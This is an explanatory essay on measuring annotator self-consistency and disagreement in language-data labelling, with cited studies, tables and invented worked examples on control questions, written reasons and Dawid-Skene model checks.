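Researchers seldom measure self-consistency. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported it. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, with 50 texts for each of four tasks. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people judge 96 posts for hate speech and judge them again two to eight weeks later. The table gives raw percentage agreement:

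| Task | Two people agree | Same person agrees with earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Positive, negative or objective | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a phrase refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Hate speech | 64.2% | 74.5% |

On offensive language, two people disagreed on 31.7% of texts, and one person labeling the same text again disagreed with themselves on 25.6%. Two people who leaned the same way would disagree about that often from wavering alone, so stable differences are needed to explain only about six percentage points. The gap between the two rates is largest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that researchers usually consider more objective. The texts in the first four rows had high disagreement in the original data, so people probably wavered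 more on them than they would on ordinary texts.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that low agreement between annotators with high self-consistency indicates subjective views, while low figures for both indicate ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their categories had no significant relationship with the agreement figures. But the two researchers' agreement with each other was also low, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, so their categories were a poor standard for the test.

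Estimating one annotator's repeat rate takes many repeated items. Someone who would repeat 75% of answers in the long run can easily score from 55% to 95% on 20 items. The repeats also need to be far enough apart, because annotators who remember their first answer may give it again. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which consistency fell as the gap grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month. Most projects that collect repeats collect them in a single session, which probably makes annotators look more consistent than they are. In the hate-speech study, half the repeated posts appeared in the annotator's other language, German or English. People were slightly more consistent on these (76.9%, against 72.3% in the same language), so memory for the exact wording probably didn't inflate the results.

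A longer gap between repeat annotations gives people more time to change their minds. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries stayed fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert tended to use much the same sequence of functions each time but start it one step earlier or later. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, and unfamiliarity with the labels can't explain it because the expert had designed them. A filter that removes annotators who rarely repeat their own labels would still remove this expert.

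Annotators can also change their standards together. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had two people score 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old scores, but at 0.68 with each other. They seem to have moved toward a common standard, in which case their inconsistency reflected learning.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha. But when annotators rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that they had stable personal standards, although two random ratings on a five-point scale would also be that close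 52% of the time.

Very high consistency can be suspicious. Shvets tested three language models on the myths, and their repeated labels agreed with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85, partly because the runs were almost simultaneous. A crowdworker who pastes every text into a chatbot could therefore look more reliable than one who reads the texts.

### Questions with known answers

A control question has an answer that any attentive annotator should know. The hate-speech study included four in each round, all clear-cut examples of hateful language. Someone answering at random would have a 0.4% chance of passing all eight, but someone who always clicked "hateful" would be certain to pass. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, 22 passed. Abercrombie and colleagues excluded the other six, but report that agreement was similar with them included.

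One of the 22 people who passed the control questions gave the same answer only 20% of the time when asked the same questions again. Random clicking on a two-option question would give about 50%, so this person had apparently reversed most of their answers, perhaps by confusing the buttons, whose order the researchers had shuffled.

Barthet and colleagues gave annotators two control tasks before asking them to rate how engaging some game videos were. The annotators turned a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen for one minute and the pitch of a tone for another. Performance on these tasks predicted with up to 80% accuracy who would rate engagement reliably. The tasks can detect inattention, slow reactions and broken headphones, but not a misunderstanding of "engagement". Because the researchers defined reliability as agreement with the other annotators, the prediction would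 count as wrong for someone who tracked the tone perfectly but sincerely found different games engaging.

A control question can also use the subjective task itself. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included some pairs of identical answers. People may reasonably disagree about how similar two answers are, but not when the answers are the same. For preference labels, a control question could pair a relevant answer with a reply to a different question.

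Response times can also help identify carelessness. An answer that arrives before anyone could have read the text is almost certainly careless, but a spammer can get around a minimum response time by waiting. A strict minimum may also remove some kinds of sincere ratings more than others. Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß (2024) found in *Eyes Don't Lie* that how long people looked at parts of a text was related to how hateful they rated it. Discarding the fastest answers could therefore shift the average rating even if everyone was paying attention.

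### Confidence and reasons

Asking annotators how sure they are can separate firm dissent from doubt. In *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 90 German sentences about women by 43 people, who also reported their confidence in each rating. People were confident in 881 of the 1,451 ratings that departed most from other people's (61%), and in 1,137 of the 1,912 that were close to other people's (59%). Because these shares are about the same, doubt doesn't explain why people departed from the average.

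"Confident" here means more confident than usual for that annotator, because the researchers standardised each person's answers. This stops habitually confident people from dominating the confident group, but someone who clicked both scales at random would also contribute to it. Confidence ratings also can't reveal a confident misreading.

In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose more than one label for a pair of sentences, but 83% of responses contained only one. The researchers conclude that much of the variation in labels comes from differences between people rather than from each person's uncertainty. To show that those single choices were stable, they would have needed to ask the same annotators about the same pairs again.

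Written reasons provide more information because other people can examine them. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 reasons without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. They upheld 88.6% of their own reasons, and a majority of the other three upheld 82.8%.

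Some rejected reasons were clearly slips. One text said that Jesuits made little effort to convert people in Asia, but an annotator marked it as supporting the claim that Jesuits helped to convert them. The annotator's reason mentioned a speaker who didn't understand, though neither sentence had a speaker. All four annotators, including the one who wrote the reason, rejected it.

Other cases are less clear. In one, the text said that a newspaper might charge as little as five or six cents for a preprint, and an annotator thought this contradicted a price of up to five dollars. The annotator later rejected that reason, but two other annotators accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error because the only annotator who had chosen it withdrew it. But by then that annotator had read everyone else's reasons and may have changed their mind.

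Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that annotators no longer supported after reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 when they instead removed labels that other annotators rejected. The larger increase is partly automatic, because removing the labels most people reject leaves less to disagree about. Each pair still had an average of 1.5 labels after self-review, so much of the disagreement was probably sincere.

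*From Ground Truth to Measurement* reanalyses these judgments and shows that annotators differed greatly in how often they rejected their own reasons. By its estimates, a typical annotator rejected about 7%, and annotators one standard deviation below and above that would reject about 2% and 21%. Self-review therefore partly measures how self-critical annotators are.

The researchers also conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single truth, partly because certain annotators were especially likely to accept certain others' reasons. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. By their own criterion, differences between authors and between pairs should far outweigh differences between items, but the variance was 0.02 for authors, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. In four of the 16 pairings, people also judged their own reasons, which they may have favoured.

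For affective ratings, an annotator's reason can show that they misheard a line or confused two characters, but not that "this made me sad" is mistaken. Reasons are also slow to collect, since the two rounds of *VariErr NLI* took each annotator about five minutes per sentence pair.

### Instructions that impose or invite

Whether a dissenting answer is a mistake depends on whether the instructions set a standard or ask for personal views. To find out where disagreement comes from, one could randomly give half the annotators a strict definition and ask the other half for their own view. If people disagree much less under the definition, many of the differences came from personal standards. The disagreement that remains could come from slips, spam, hard items or an unclear rule, and this comparison alone can't separate those causes.

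Mixing the two kinds of instruction makes the answers harder to interpret. The hate-speech study used minimal instructions to encourage personal views, but also showed annotators a definition of hateful language on every page, so a dissenting annotator may have disagreed with the definition or misapplied it. Annotators' self-consistency had a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.89 in an earlier study where experts labelled abusive language under closer supervision. The stricter setting may have raised consistency, but the studies also used different people and texts.

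Annotators can agree because they follow the same rule, even when the rule measures the wrong thing. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of a project that sorted television programmes by violence. Its detailed rules led to high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would share that judgement, so the labels were a poor guide to what the public considers violent.

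### Simulating data from a fitted model

If it's too late to collect more data, an analyst can still check whether the labels resemble data simulated from the fitted Dawid-Skene model. The analyst draws a latent label for each item from the estimated prevalences, then draws each annotator's answer from the row of their confusion matrix for that label, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If a statistic of the real data falls outside the range of its simulated values, the model doesn't capture that feature of the data.

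In the invented crowd of ten, Dawid-Skene gives the eight majority annotators an accuracy of 100% and the other two 70%. Simulating from those estimates gives the wrong vote splits:

| Vote | Real clips | Simulated clips |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 70% | 49% |
| 9–1 | 0% | 42% |
| 8–2 | 30% | 9% |

The model assumes that the two minority annotators depart from the majority independently, so it underestimates how often they agree with each other and gets the vote splits wrong. Comparing vote splits therefore reveals a misfit that the one-factor test from cultural consensus theory did not detect.

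In *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) compared simulated data with the judgements of five dentists who had examined about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. Data simulated from Dawid-Skene had too many X-rays with middling vote splits. Models that gave each X-ray its own difficulty came much closer to the real splits.

But a good fit doesn't show that the dissenters were wrong. In the simplest of these models, leaving aside differences between the two labels,

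P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose the majority annotators in the invented crowd have an ability of 15 and the minority 5, and that difficulty is 0 for uncontested clips and 10 for contested ones. Everyone is then right at least 99% of the time on the uncontested clips, but on the contested ones the majority is right 99% of the time and the minority only 1%. A model with these values reproduces the vote splits and the agreement between the two minority annotators almost exactly, but it still counts the minority's sincere answers as errors.

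Excess agreement within a cluster of annotators can come from a shared view, a shared misreading, or copying. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* adds that the members may use the same shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if they share many words, or that experts may form one cluster and novices another. To tell these causes apart, the analyst has to go back to the annotators, for example to ask for their reasons on the items where the cluster disagrees with everyone else.

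The analyst may not even identify the right cluster. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted a model that assumed independent errors, then compared each pair's actual correlation with the one the model predicted. Across 504 settings, this check found some misfit 74.3% of the time. It flagged the two dependent tests only 12.1% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other two 64.9% of the time.

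This probably happens because the model's estimate of the truth shifts toward the dependent tests, as it did with the identical language models. That shift accounts for the agreement between the dependent tests but not for the agreement between the other pair. The check worked better when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. Pairwise agreement in a crowd could mislead in the same way if a few annotators share errors and the rest are mediocre.

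### Choosing a model for three datasets

Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from surface facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, to judgements that draw on a person's background and beliefs. Suppose a developer has three yes-or-no datasets at different points on that scale. Fact-checkers say whether claims made by a chatbot are accurate, listeners say whether a recorded voice sounds angry, and users say whether they prefer the warmer of two replies. Annotators come from two communities and answer every question twice, a month apart, with control questions to catch repetitive spam. The invented results are:

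| Answers that match | Accurate claim | Angry voice | Warmer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, a month apart | 92% | 85% | 85% |
| Two people from one community | 88% | 81% | 58% |
| Two people from different communities | 88% | 62% | 57% |

A single-truth model suits the accuracy labels, mainly because a clearly stated claim is accurate or not regardless of what the annotators think. The high agreement is reassuring, but a shared false belief could also produce it, so the developer should check a sample of claims against good sources. Even if the communities had agreed on only 62% of claims, giving each community its own truth would be a mistake. The developer would need to find out which community was wrong more often and allow for correlated errors.

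The voice labels are meant to record how angry each voice sounds to listeners, which can differ between communities. Listeners agree with others from their own community almost as often as they agree with their own earlier labels, so a model with one true label per voice for each community captures most of the stable differences. A model with a single true label per voice would treat the smaller community's reading as error. That model would be appropriate if the developer had trained all the listeners to apply one definition of an angry voice. If the developer wanted to know what the speakers felt, none of these models would be enough without the speakers' own reports.

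The developer needs to model tone labels individually, because users repeat their own choices 85% of the time but agree with other people only slightly more often than chance, and sharing a community makes almost no difference to that agreement. A model that assumes one true answer per community would assign many users a preference they don't have. The developer can instead predict each user's choices from their earlier ones, giving more weight to users who answer consistently. A user who passes the control questions but repeats only half of their choices may be indifferent to tone or careless about subtle differences. The developer doesn't need to know which, because neither kind of answer helps predict what that user will prefer.
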